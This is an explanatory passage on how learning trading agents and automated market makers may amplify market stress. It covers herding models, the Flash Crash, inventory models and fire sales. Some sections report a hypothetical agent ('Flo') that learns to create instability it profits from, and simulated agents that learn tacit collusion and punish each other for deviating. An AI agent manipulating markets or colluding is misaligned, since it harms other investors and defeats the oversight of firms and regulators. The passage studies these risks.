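Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, applies these ideas to AI agents. The November preprint is mostly mathematical, with simulations to check the results. Its agents trade through an automated market maker, a formula that sets prices on many cryptocurrency exchanges. The formula manages a pool of two assets and keeps the product of their quantities constant. If a pool holds 1,000 tokens and £100,000, the price is £100 per token. A buyer who pays in £1,000, or 1% of the pool's cash, receives 9.9 tokens and raises the price by about 2%, to about £102.

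Aldridge defines three types of trader by their reward functions. The basic reward for all three is the profit on their holding after trading costs, divided by recent volatility, minus a penalty for holding the asset during a crash. The traders can be fully invested, half invested or out of the market, and they can't bet on a fall.

| Trader type | Change to the basic reward | Intended behaviour |
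|---|---|---|
| Rational arbitrageur | Extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading | Earns steady returns and cuts its holding as risk rises |
| Manipulator | A bonus for trading often, and little weight on later profits | Buys and sells rapidly, as a rough imitation of traders who exploit others' orders or fake activity |
| Herd-follower | A bonus for being invested after a rise and out of the market after a fall | Chases trends |

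The herd-follower's bonus is

bonus = κ × sign(recent price change) × (share invested − ½)

where κ is the size of the incentive and the sign is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. A half-invested agent receives no bonus. Aldridge proves that if κ is large enough to outweigh expected profits, trading costs and the crash penalty, a half-invested agent that looks one period ahead will buy after a rise and sell after a fall. It does so whether or not it expects to make money.

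A market with many herd-followers tends to repeat its last move, and a market with many contrarians, who trade against the last move, tends to reverse it. In the simplest version of the model, the return in each period is

r(t) = β × sign(r(t − 1)) + noise

The noise represents news, and β is the combined price impact of the herd-followers minus that of the contrarians. The table compares two markets in which the noise has a standard deviation of 1%.

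| | Herd-followers only, β = 1% | Contrarians only, β = −1% |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility per period | 1.41% | 1.41% |
| Average return after a fall | −1% | +1% |
| Chance that the price falls again | 84% | 16% |
| Average length of a run of falls | 6.3 periods | 1.2 periods |

The two markets have the same volatility because rises and falls are equally common in both. Over a long period, half of the returns are noise plus 1% and the other half are noise minus 1%. The sign of β affects only their order. Value-at-risk, expected shortfall and the frequency of large losses are therefore also the same when calculated from single-period returns. Turnover is the same too, because herd-followers and contrarians trade equally often.

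This exposes a weakness in many of the risk limits in earlier sections. A fund with a one-day VaR limit could hold the same amount in both markets, although a fall is likely to last much longer in one of them. The fund could detect the difference by calculating VaR directly from ten-day returns, but not by multiplying a one-day figure by the square root of ten, which assumes that daily returns are independent.

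The contrast between 6.3 and 1.2 periods looks more alarming than it should because it counts every negative return as stress, however small. If only falls of more than 1% count, the same formula gives average runs of 2.0 periods in the herd market and 1.02 in the contrarian market. That difference is still large, but the paper studies how long falls persist and doesn't simulate a crash with forced sales, margin calls or failing firms.

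Aldridge proposes testing for herding by counting how often a return has the same sign as the one before. If β is as large as the noise, 27 observations are enough to identify its sign with 95% confidence. If β is a tenth of the noise, guaranteeing the same confidence requires about 2,700 observations, or nearly four months of hourly prices. A regulator could use this test to find a persistent tendency to herd but would probably miss herding that began in the middle of a crisis.

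A firm that examines only its own herd-following agent may find little wrong with it. The agent sells half of its maximum holding after each fall, so it has sold everything after at most two falls, and its own stress episodes are short. But its sales make another market fall more likely, and other investors bear much of the resulting losses.

### Why profit-seekers join the herd

So far the numbers of herd-followers and contrarians have been fixed. Aldridge next adds profit-seeking traders to a market with herd-followers. Each can trade with the last move ("ride"), trade against it ("lean") or stay out. They close every position one period later and pay a fee for each round trip.

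A rider profits only from the price impact of the herd's orders, because closing its position reverses the impact of its own order. Before the fee, its expected profit is the herd's price impact multiplied by the probability that the next move repeats the last. A trader that leans against the herd makes the opposite trade, so its expected loss is that same amount plus the fee. No profit-seeking trader therefore leans against the herd in the long run.

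Riding a trend also becomes more profitable as more traders do it, because their orders make a new trend more likely to continue. Economists call such choices strategic complements. In Aldridge's example, the herd's price impact is 0.3 standard deviations of the news, and the fee is 0.2 standard deviations.

| Share of profit-seeking traders who ride | Chance that the last move repeats | Profit before the fee | Profit after the fee | Average run of falls |
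|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0.185 | −0.015 | 2.62 periods |
| Half | 70% | 0.211 | 0.011 | 3.36 periods |
| All | 72% | 0.216 | 0.016 | 3.59 periods |

Traders who ride a price move lose money and stop if there are too few of them, but make money and attract others if there are enough. In this example, the tipping point is about 21% of traders when nobody leans against the move.

Aldridge checked this with a simple form of reinforcement learning, which repeatedly estimated the profit from each choice and moved traders towards the more profitable ones. When 15% of traders went with the herd at the start, their share fell to 0.9%, but when 40% did, their share rose to 98%. In both simulations, another 15% traded against the herd at the start, and almost none did by the end. The learning rule and the market were the same in both, but the different starting shares made the runs of falls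 differ in length by more than a third.

By the figures in the table, the tipping occurs only when the fee is between 0.185 and 0.216, where the outcome depends on the starting point. Below that range, riding is profitable even for a lone trader, so profit-seeking traders would all join the herd wherever they started. Above it, riding is unprofitable for everyone.

A more basic limitation is that Aldridge's market has no outside price or known value to which the price must return, so it leaves out the trader from the start of this section, who buys at £90 because the share is worth £100. Aldridge acknowledges that trading against an outside price could counteract the herd. The result is most relevant to assets whose value is hard to judge, or to moments when the traders who do know the value have run out of capital. Aldridge also assumes, unrealistically, that herd-followers trade the same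 amount after a tiny fall as after a large one.

### Paying traders to take the other side

In Aldridge's model, leaning against the herd becomes profitable when traders are paid to do it. Market makers buy when the herd sells and sell when it buys, as a leaning trader would, but they earn a spread on each order instead of paying a fee. They therefore stay in the market as long as the spread exceeds their expected loss from the herd's next orders.

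In the example, market makers who handle all the herd's orders reduce the average run of falls from 2.62 to 2.00 periods if nobody rides the trend. They make a new trend less likely to continue, but they don't weaken an established one, because by then they are also closing their earlier positions.

Market makers can also leave suddenly. When Aldridge sets the spread at 0.2 and gradually increases the number of riders, trends become more persistent and market makers earn less from each order. They all leave once riding capital reaches 0.51, in the same units as the herd's 0.3. The average run of falls then jumps from 3.00 to 3.37 periods.

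Market makers that leave when riding capital reaches 0.51 return only when it falls below 0.21. The first to return any sooner would lose money, because trends are more persistent once no market makers are left. In simulations where traders learned gradually, the gap was wider, with market makers leaving at about 0.6 and returning at about 0.1.

The model also implies that a uniform trading fee can drive out the riders but can't induce anyone to lean, since leaning would lose money even with no fee. Paying those who take the other side of the herd's orders can induce them to lean. Like the rest of the model, these results are mathematical conclusions about a stylized market, and Aldridge has not tested them on records of real market makers.

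### What trained agents did with cryptocurrency prices

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gives some evidence about trained agents. It used the three reward functions to train neural networks on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. Each agent traded alone at recorded prices, which its orders could not move.

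The herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while the manipulators had the fewest but longest. The rational arbitrageurs generally had the steadiest returns relative to risk. But for two of the three currencies, one of the two training methods produced an arbitrageur that held nothing. The researchers attribute this to the objective's strong penalty for volatility. An agent can avoid that penalty completely by never investing, so the objective was clearly mis-specified.

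The arbitrageurs that did trade earned steady returns, but the researchers interpret their strategy as cutting holdings after price drops. The information that influenced them most was how far the price had fallen from its seven-day high. If their orders could move prices, such selling would transmit the shock. Their reward also penalized volatility and holding during a crash, so this is not evidence about a pure profit objective.

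The results are also preliminary. The researchers judged them largely by eye from charts covering about 1,750 hours. They say the findings are based on one training run per configuration, but elsewhere in the paper they mention averages over five runs.

The market data in the study don't show the herding that drives Aldridge's theory. If prices tended to repeat their last move, the variance of two-hour returns would be more than twice that of one-hour returns. It was only 1.0% to 1.7% above double, a difference that is not statistically significant. Runs of hourly losses above 2% lasted slightly longer than chance would predict, at 1.09 to 1.13 hours instead of 1.02 to 1.04. But Aldridge and colleagues attribute this to volatile hours tending to follow one another, which can happen without herding.

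An average over two years could hide shorter periods of herding, and Aldridge proposes looking for them after controlling for volatility. The theory shows how profit-seeking agents could lengthen a fall, but there is no evidence yet that they have done so in this market.

### Could an agent learn to make a fall worse?

In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, then a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made a broader argument about profit objectives (Hall, 2024). He used an extended thought experiment about two neural networks, "Val" and "Flo", that choose and carry out their own trades. He did not present them as systems he had seen in the market.

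Val estimates what assets are worth, then buys the cheap ones and sells the expensive ones. In normal times this should bring prices closer to values. But Hall assumes Val would also have risk limits and have to close positions after large losses, so even Val could become a seller in a deep fall. He also worries that a small price change might abruptly switch a network like Val from buying to selling, since image-recognition networks can misidentify a picture after changes too small for people to see.

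Flo predicts what other traders will do. If an asset is already cheap but Flo predicts more selling, it sells too, as the speculators and the predatory trader did in the examples above. Hall adds that if Flo learns that it makes its largest profits in unstable markets, it has an incentive to create or worsen the instability. This behaviour might appear only when a shock hits.

Flo could plausibly go from anticipating a fall to causing one, but only if it traded on a scale that moves prices and learned that its own trades had helped create the conditions it profited from. An agent trained only on recorded prices can't learn this. An agent trained alongside others in a simulated market could, and so could one that keeps learning while it trades.

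Hall points out that human traders already have the same incentive and that rules against market abuse restrain them. His main remedy is to train agents to comply with these rules and test whether they do. The risk he describes comes from an unconstrained profit objective, which few firms would knowingly give a trading system.

Hall's claim about amplification is directly about market stress, but he offers no experiment or historical case in which a learning agent behaved like Flo. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though he named herding as a potential risk.

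### Agents that learn to collude

Hall also warned that profit-seeking agents might learn to collude, and for this claim he could cite experiments. They come from the Wharton School study mentioned earlier, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). The researchers put learning agents in a simulated market, where each agent knew an asset's true value and received its own trading profit as its reward. The market also included random traders and investors who did not respond to information. A market maker set the price after seeing the combined orders of the agents and the random traders.

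An agent that knows an asset is underpriced gains by buying it, but a large order pushes the price up and reduces the profit on each unit. Two such agents would earn the most together if both placed small orders. But each has a reason to place a larger one, and when both do, competition moves the price closer to the true value and lowers their profits. In this study, collusion means that both agents keep their orders small.

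Dou and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which an agent stores a score for each action in each situation and updates it from experience. They ran 1,000 simulations for each set of market conditions, continuing each one until the agents' strategies had not changed for a million periods. The agents could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

When there was little random trading and many investors who did not respond to information, the agents learned to keep their orders small and to punish each other for trading more. If the price moved far enough from its expected level, both agents traded aggressively for about two periods and then returned to small orders. Their profits were about 10% higher than under competition, roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned. The extra profit disappeared when the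 researchers stopped the agents from seeing the previous period's price, which is good evidence that the agents were using the price to monitor each other.

When there was a lot of random trading, the agents still earned more than they would have under competition, but because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose an aggressive strategy earns £10 on average, but each trade either gains £110 or loses £90, while a cautious strategy earns a steady £8. If the agent loses £90 the first time it tries the aggressive strategy, it gives that strategy a low score and rarely tries it again, so the score stays too low. If it gains £110 instead, it keeps using the strategy and soon discovers that the average is only £10. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and the agents become too cautious. When they all hold back, each earns more.

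In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion", arguing that colluding requires a secret agreement. The researchers themselves say that their agents had no agreement, communication or intent. The objection matters for the law, and it is particularly strong where the extra profit comes from a learning error. It matters less to other investors, because both mechanisms made the simulated market less liquid and its prices less accurate.

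It is uncertain how readily this would happen in real markets. All the agents used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but isn't essential. The agents' strategies took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision a second during American stock market hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years. Faster trading or training in a shared simulator would shorten this, but the participants and conditions in real markets don't stay the same for long.

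The study provides little evidence about market stress. Its market had no crashes, borrowing or forced sales, and the asset's value in each period was independent of its value in the period before. The researchers tested sudden shocks, but these were only extra random orders of up to 15% of an agent's usual order.

The findings could mean either less or more buying in a real fall. Agents that hold back buy less of an underpriced asset than competing traders would, so they absorb less of the selling. But when random trading was low, a large enough shock temporarily ended the collusion, and for about two periods the agents traded more aggressively on what they knew about the asset's value. If that value were well above the price, they would buy more.

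## Why do trading systems that supply liquidity withdraw under stress?

Market makers are the obvious candidates to absorb a sudden wave of selling, because their business is to buy from anyone who wants to sell. They earn the spread, the gap between their buying price (the bid) and their selling price (the ask). A market maker that buys 10,000 shares a day at £99.95 and sells them at £100.05 earns £1,000 a day.

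Buyers and sellers rarely arrive in equal numbers, though, so the market maker builds up a stock of shares, called its inventory. If it holds 5,000 shares when the price drops by 2%, it loses £10,000, or ten days' income. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernández Vicente, 2025) explains that a market maker controls this risk mainly through the bid and ask prices it sets, and that spreads are typically wider in thinly traded markets.

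A market maker also risks trading with someone who knows more than it does. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows how this risk affects the spread. Suppose a share will be worth either £101 or £99, with equal probability. One trader in ten knows which, and the rest buy or sell at random. When somebody buys, the probability that the share is worth £101 rises to 55%, so its expected value is £100.10. To break even, the market maker must therefore sell for at least £100.10 and, by the same reasoning, buy for at most £99.90.

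In a crisis, the share might be worth £105 or £95, and four traders in ten might know which. The break-even prices are then £102 and £98, so the spread grows from 20p to £4. If the wider spread deters uninformed traders, only the informed ones remain, and trading can stop altogether.

AI may make it harder to judge which traders are informed. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that people may be unable, even in principle, to interpret an AI agent's decision rule, and that this can make prices harder to interpret. A market maker that can't tell why an agent is selling has a reason to assume the agent has bad news about the asset and lower its bid.

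### The inventory model

The standard model of inventory risk comes from Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-Frequency Trading in a Limit Order Book*. Their market maker wants profit but dislikes uncertainty about it. It sets its bid and ask at equal distances from a central price:

central price = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Here s is the mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best ask in the market. The inventory is q, which is negative if the market maker has sold shares it must buy back. Its dislike of risk is γ, volatility is σ, and T − t is the time left until the end of trading. The spread between its two quotes is

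spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/κ)

where κ measures how fast orders thin out as a quote moves away from the mid-price.

Suppose a share trades at £100 with a day left, and the market maker counts its inventory in lots of 1,000 shares. Let γ be 0.1 and κ be 10. At this value of κ, a quote 10p further from the mid-price attracts about 63% fewer orders. If the price varies by £1 a day, γσ²(T − t) is 10p. The market maker then lowers its central price by 10p for each lot it holds and sets a spread of 30p, of which 10p depends on volatility.

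If volatility doubles to £2 a day, σ² quadruples. Each lot now lowers the central price by 40p, and the part of the spread that depends on volatility also grows to 40p. The other 20p stays the same, so the whole spread doubles to 60p.

| Inventory | Bid and ask at a volatility of £1 | Bid and ask at a volatility of £2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 lots to buy back | £100.35 and £100.65 | £101.70 and £102.30 |
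| None | £99.85 and £100.15 | £99.70 and £100.30 |
| 1 lot | £99.75 and £100.05 | £99.30 and £99.90 |
| 5 lots | £99.35 and £99.65 | £97.70 and £98.30 |

When the market maker holds one lot, it moves its bid from 25p below the mid-price to 70p below. Under the model's order formula, sellers will accept that bid about one-ninetieth as often. The market maker is still quoting but has almost stopped buying, even though the program is working correctly and meeting its objective exactly.

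With five lots, it goes further and offers shares at £98.30 when the market price is £100. In practice it would sell to anyone still bidding more than that, which would transmit the shock. A market maker that has to buy shares back bids above the market price. The direction of a market maker's trades therefore depends on its inventory, but in a long fall most market makers' inventories will grow because they buy from the sellers.

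Avellaneda and Stoikov compared this strategy in simulations with one that always centred its quotes on the mid-price. Their strategy earned slightly less on average, but its profits varied only about half as much, which seems a good trade-off for the firm.

The model leaves out several things that matter in a crisis. It assumes that traders have no private information and that the market maker can sell any remaining inventory at the mid-price when trading ends. Both assumptions lead the market maker to take more risk than a real one should. The model also keeps κ fixed, whereas hurried sellers will accept worse prices. If κ falls to 5, the spread in the high-volatility case widens from 60p to 80p. But wider spreads make each trade more profitable, which should attract market makers with empty inventories and plenty of capital. They may not arrive in time, though, and a margin spiral may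 leave them with less capital.

### What learning market makers are rewarded for

Avellaneda and Stoikov derived their strategy mathematically, whereas a market maker that uses reinforcement learning learns its strategy from a reward, usually its profit minus a penalty for holding inventory. Designers choose the size and form of the penalty.

The table shows how much three rules discourage an agent from buying one more lot. The penalties are invented, and q is again the number of lots the agent holds.

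| Lots already held | Penalty of £1 × q² | Penalty of £10 × q | Cap of 10 lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1 | £10 | no penalty |
| 5 | £11 | £10 | no penalty |
| 10 | £21 | £10 | purchase forbidden |

Under the squared penalty, the agent lowers its bid gradually as its inventory grows. Under the cap, it has no reason to change its bid until its inventory is close to the limit, and then it abruptly stops buying. Other traders can see the gradual withdrawal coming, but the abrupt one may surprise them.

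A less obvious choice is whether the inventory penalty depends on volatility. In the standard model, an agent with a fixed penalty on squared inventory quotes the same prices whether volatility is £1 or £2, because its expected profit on inventory is zero in both cases and nothing else in its reward depends on volatility. Avellaneda and Stoikov's market maker behaves as if its penalty were ½γσ²q², where γ is its risk aversion, σ is volatility and q is its inventory, so doubling volatility quadruples the penalty on the same inventory.

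In *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues found that agents rewarded for plain profit tended to hold inventory and speculate on the price, so they tested another form of reward, which gave agents less credit for price changes. For example, if an agent earns £50 from the spread and its inventory gains £200, it receives less than full credit for the £200.

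| Reward | If the price rises | If the price falls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain profit | £250 | −£150 |
| Ignores gains and losses on inventory | £50 | £50 |
| Ignores gains but counts losses | £50 | −£150 |

The last version worked best for Spooner and colleagues, and it makes sense for a firm that wants its agent to profit from the spread. But this reward counts only the losses from holding inventory. The expected penalty grows in proportion to volatility, so the agent has an incentive to buy less when prices become unstable.

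The fixed penalty keeps the agent quoting generously, but only until its losses reach the firm's own limit and the firm shuts it down. The fixed penalty may therefore not be the better choice for regulators. Suppose the agent holds 10,000 shares and the firm's limit is a loss of £30,000, which takes a £3 fall in the price. If daily price changes follow the bell curve, the chance of such a fall in one day is about 1 in 740 when volatility is £1 a day, and about 1 in 15 when it is £2. Market makers in Aldridge's model of herding also leave abruptly, and they return only long after conditions have improved.

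Researchers have recently treated the penalty as something to tune. Fernández Vicente, whose research JPMorgan partly funded, trained neural-network market makers in a simulated stock market with penalty weights between 0 and 100. Fernández Vicente also treated profit and inventory as two separate objectives and looked for strategies that could not do better on one without doing worse on the other. A firm can then choose its trade-off openly, although the liquidity other investors receive is not one of the objectives.

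The thesis and another study from 2025 both tested agents in changing conditions. Fernández Vicente trained agents against zero, one, five or seven rivals, then combined several trained strategies, giving more weight to those that had done well recently. This should help when a market changes over days or weeks, but in a crash that lasts minutes, the agent would have to lose money before it learned which strategy to drop.

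Zimmer and Costa (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control on Non-Stationary Limit Order Book Dynamics*, tested a learning agent in a simulator where volatility, spreads and order arrivals varied over time. They compared it with a mathematical solution and concluded that it could work effectively in such conditions. They judged the agent by its own returns and risk. An agent can do very well on both measures by leaving the market at the right moment, so the result is encouraging for the firm but provides little evidence about who would buy in a crash.

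### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented withdrawal of automated market makers happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The programs involved mostly followed rules that people had written. US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their joint account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

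Traders were already nervous about European government debt. The value of waiting buy orders for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, had fallen from nearly $6bn early that morning to $2.65bn by 2:30 p.m. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1bn, to hedge shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

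The 9% volume target was a mis-specified objective. Its purpose was presumably to sell without disturbing the market, and in calm conditions a busy market can absorb more sales. But volume also jumps when panicked traders pass contracts back and forth among themselves. The target requires selling 900 contracts in a minute when 10,000 change hands, but 4,500 when panic raises volume to 50,000 and buyers are scarce.

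The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. Within the previous 12 months, the same fund group had made another sale at least as large, using manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts that time took more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold a position for long, were among the first buyers.

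| Time | What happened in the E-mini |
|---|---|
| From 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling; high-frequency traders build up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 p.m. | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m. | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
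| 2:45:28 p.m. | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds, after which prices steady and recover |

The high-frequency traders usually kept their combined inventory below three or four thousand contracts in either direction, about 5% of what the fund wanted to sell. Once they approached that level, they began to sell too, as the inventory model predicts. They still accounted for about half of all trading in the last seconds before the pause, but they were mostly trading with each other. Waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58m, less than 1% of the morning's level.

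Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied individual transactions on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices collapsed, which supports the view that their programs were working normally. A rule for selling off inventory had looked harmless on ordinary days, when buyers soon appeared, but without those buyers it made the traders sell as prices fell.

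In individual shares, many market makers had set their systems to pause automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Staff then had to consider whether the price data were wrong, whether their firm was near its risk limits and whether exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some firms widened their spreads and others stopped quoting. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and some shares traded for a penny.

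### Who caused it?

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected to the attention given to the fund. It pointed out that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of trading while the program ran, and that the fund sold more than half its contracts as the market recovered.

Both points are correct, but the fund's share of trading understates its effect because fast traders were passing so many contracts back and forth. The regulators also calculated that, among investors who were not intermediaries, net sellers sold over 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., while net buyers bought about 50,000. The fund alone sold about 35,000, which is more than the gap of about 30,000, so there would have been enough buyers if it had stayed out and everyone else had traded as they did.

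Another explanation is that market makers had reason to leave because they were already losing money to better-informed traders. In *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) attributed these losses to trading that had become increasingly one-sided for hours before the crash. In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) disputed the evidence and found that the measure behind this argument peaked only after the crash.

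In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the 2010 flash crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They blamed market conditions that day, combined with a large sale carried out in a particularly disruptive way.

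The evidence that the volume target did much of the damage is therefore fairly strong, though the target would have done less in a calmer market. The high-frequency traders did not start the fall. They held small inventories, so they could delay it for only a few minutes, and their own selling then made it worse.

### Better markets on ordinary days

There is good evidence that automated trading lowers trading costs most of the time. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, studied the New York Stock Exchange's move in 2003 to update its published quotes automatically, which made algorithmic trading easier. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, particularly for large companies. The exchange introduced the change for different shares at different times, which makes this finding more convincing than a simple comparison of spreads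 before and after trading was automated.

High-frequency traders also absorb some shocks. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, examined their trading when share prices rose or fell unusually far in a short time. They found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused these movements. When a single share fell sharply, these traders on average bought what others were selling. But when several shares moved sharply at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied.

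The inventory model likely explains this. A market maker that trades 500 stocks can easily carry a large holding in one of them, because losses on that stock will probably not coincide with losses on the others. If all 500 fall together, its whole inventory loses money and it reaches its limits on every stock at once. Liquidity is therefore least reliable when the whole market falls, which is when investors need it most.

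Human market makers were not obviously more dependable. In October 1987 investors complained that dealers in smaller American shares had stopped answering their telephones. It is therefore fair to compare automated market makers with human ones who also had limited capital and could also stop trading. Computers withdraw faster, but they can also return faster, and the E-mini began to recover after a five-second pause.

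### Hall's warning about AI agents

Jonathan Hall said in a 2024 speech that trading agents could increase efficiency in good times but could also lead to an "increasingly brittle and highly correlated financial market", as quoted in Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*. He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech at a workshop on quantitative finance (Bank of England, *Speeches*). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), published the next day, reported his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

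Misalignment between a firm and its agent, Hall's theme, could make an AI market maker unreliable. A firm that uses Avellaneda and Stoikov's formula can calculate in advance what its program will bid at any volatility, but if it uses a neural network or a language model, it may not learn until a crisis under what conditions the model will stop bidding.

But removing the misalignment would not necessarily keep the agent in the market. A firm that is losing money on its inventory usually wants to stop buying, so a perfectly obedient agent would withdraw too. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee similarly said that same month that automated movements of deposits and investments could put pressure on liquidity even when each AI system worked as intended. The committee also considered the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions limited so far,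 and Hall's warning is likewise about what such agents could do.

Human supervision would be a weak safeguard at the speed these systems trade. In 2010, high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, too quickly for anyone to approve each trade. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human for all of an agent's actions was unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. She also warned that agents could amplify volatility if they responded in similar ways to the same triggers. For market makers, the trigger might simply be a shared estimate of volatility. If ten of them double their estimates in the same second, all ten lower their bids, and a seller who gets a bad price from one can't get a better price from the others.

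## Can systems with individually sound objectives cause a crisis together?

Regulators and risk managers usually set limits for one firm at a time. A leverage cap makes a fund less likely to fail, provided the fund's sales barely move the price. But if several funds hold the same asset, each fund's sales cause losses for the others and may push them over their caps. Limits that would protect each fund on its own can then increase losses for all of them.

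### Two funds and one bond

Suppose Fund A and Fund B each hold £100m of the same bond and have a leverage cap of 10. Fund A has £10m of capital, so it is at its cap. Fund B has £10.5m, so it stays under the cap unless the bond loses more than about 0.6% of its value. Each £1m of sales lowers the bond's price by 0.05%.

Fund A now loses £2m on an unrelated trade. Its remaining £8m of capital supports only £80m of bonds, so it sells £20m and the price falls by 1%. Fund B loses £1m as a result. Its capital of £9.5m supports £95m of bonds, but it holds £99m, so it has to sell £4m. Fund A has also lost money on its remaining bonds and has to sell again.

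| Round | Fund A sells | Fund B sells | Further fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20.0m | none | 1.00% |
| 2 | £7.2m | £4.0m | 0.56% |
| 3 | £3.6m | £4.8m | 0.42% |
| All later rounds | £7.5m | £9.9m | 0.87% |
| Total | £38.3m | £18.7m | about 2.8% |

Fund B loses about £2.6m, a quarter of its capital, because of a trade it had no part in. Without its leverage cap, it could have kept its bonds, the price would have fallen by only about 1.5%, and it would have lost £1.5m. The cap therefore increased both funds' losses. But without it, Fund B would have finished with a leverage of 11 and less protection against the next fall, so its lenders might still have preferred the cap.

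A stress test of Fund B alone would miss this danger unless it assumed that Fund A would sell. To predict that sale, Fund B would need to know what other funds hold and how close they are to their limits, but funds normally keep this information secret.

### Fire sales across many banks

Economists call hurried selling at depressed prices a fire sale. Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *Vulnerable Banks*, extended the two-fund calculation to many banks and many assets. In their model, a bank that loses money sells some of everything it holds to return to its target leverage. For each asset, the loss that its sales cause another bank is

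loss = other bank's holding × price impact per pound sold × amount sold

The damage to the whole system is the sum of these losses across all assets and banks. Two banks can harm each other through falling asset prices even if neither has lent to the other. The damage is greatest when highly leveraged banks hold large amounts of the same hard-to-sell assets. When Greenwood and his colleagues applied the model to large European banks, they assumed that selling €10bn of any asset lowers its price by 0.1%. The results depend heavily on this figure, which is difficult to measure in a crisis.

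In *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk*, Duarte and Eisenbach (2021) used the same approach to build an index of how vulnerable American banks were to fire sales. The index began rising quickly in 2004 and had tripled by 2008. Most of the increase came from banks adjusting their leverage faster and from the concentration of illiquid assets. The index is calculated from balance sheets rather than from records of actual fire sales, but its early rise suggests that overlapping holdings can reveal a danger before markets become volatile.

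Cont and Schaanning (2017), in *Fire Sales, Indirect Contagion and Systemic Stress Testing*, replaced the leverage target with a cap, so that banks sell only after they breach it. A small shock may then cause no forced sales, while a larger one can start several rounds. Fund B similarly sells nothing until the bond has lost 0.6%. Using data on European banks, they found that moderately large shocks could lead to substantial further losses, even under optimistic assumptions about how much selling markets could absorb. These further losses varied so much between banks that a regulator could not reproduce them by assuming a larger initial shock.

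### The quant funds of August 2007

All three studies describe fixed rules for banks. A well-known case among hedge funds occurred in the second week of August 2007, when many quantitative equity funds suffered very large losses within days. These funds used statistical models to choose which shares to buy and which to short (bet against), but people decided how much to borrow and when to cut back. The funds typically bought and shorted similar amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them.

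Because the funds did not publish their trades, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. The table shows its returns with $4 of shares bought and $4 shorted for every $1 of capital.

| Date | Simulated return | Value of an initial $100 | S&P 500 index |
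|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −4.6% | $95 | +0.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −11.3% | $85 | +1.4% |
| Thursday 9 August | −11.4% | $75 | −3.0% |
| Friday 10 August | +23.7% | $93 | 0.0% |

A fund that kept its positions all week would have lost about 7%, but one that closed them on Thursday evening would have lost 25%.

Khandani and Lo inferred that one or more large funds had to close their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses in other markets. To close its positions, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back those it has shorted. Both trades move prices against any fund with similar positions. Those funds then reach their loss limits or reduce their borrowing, and their trades cause further losses.

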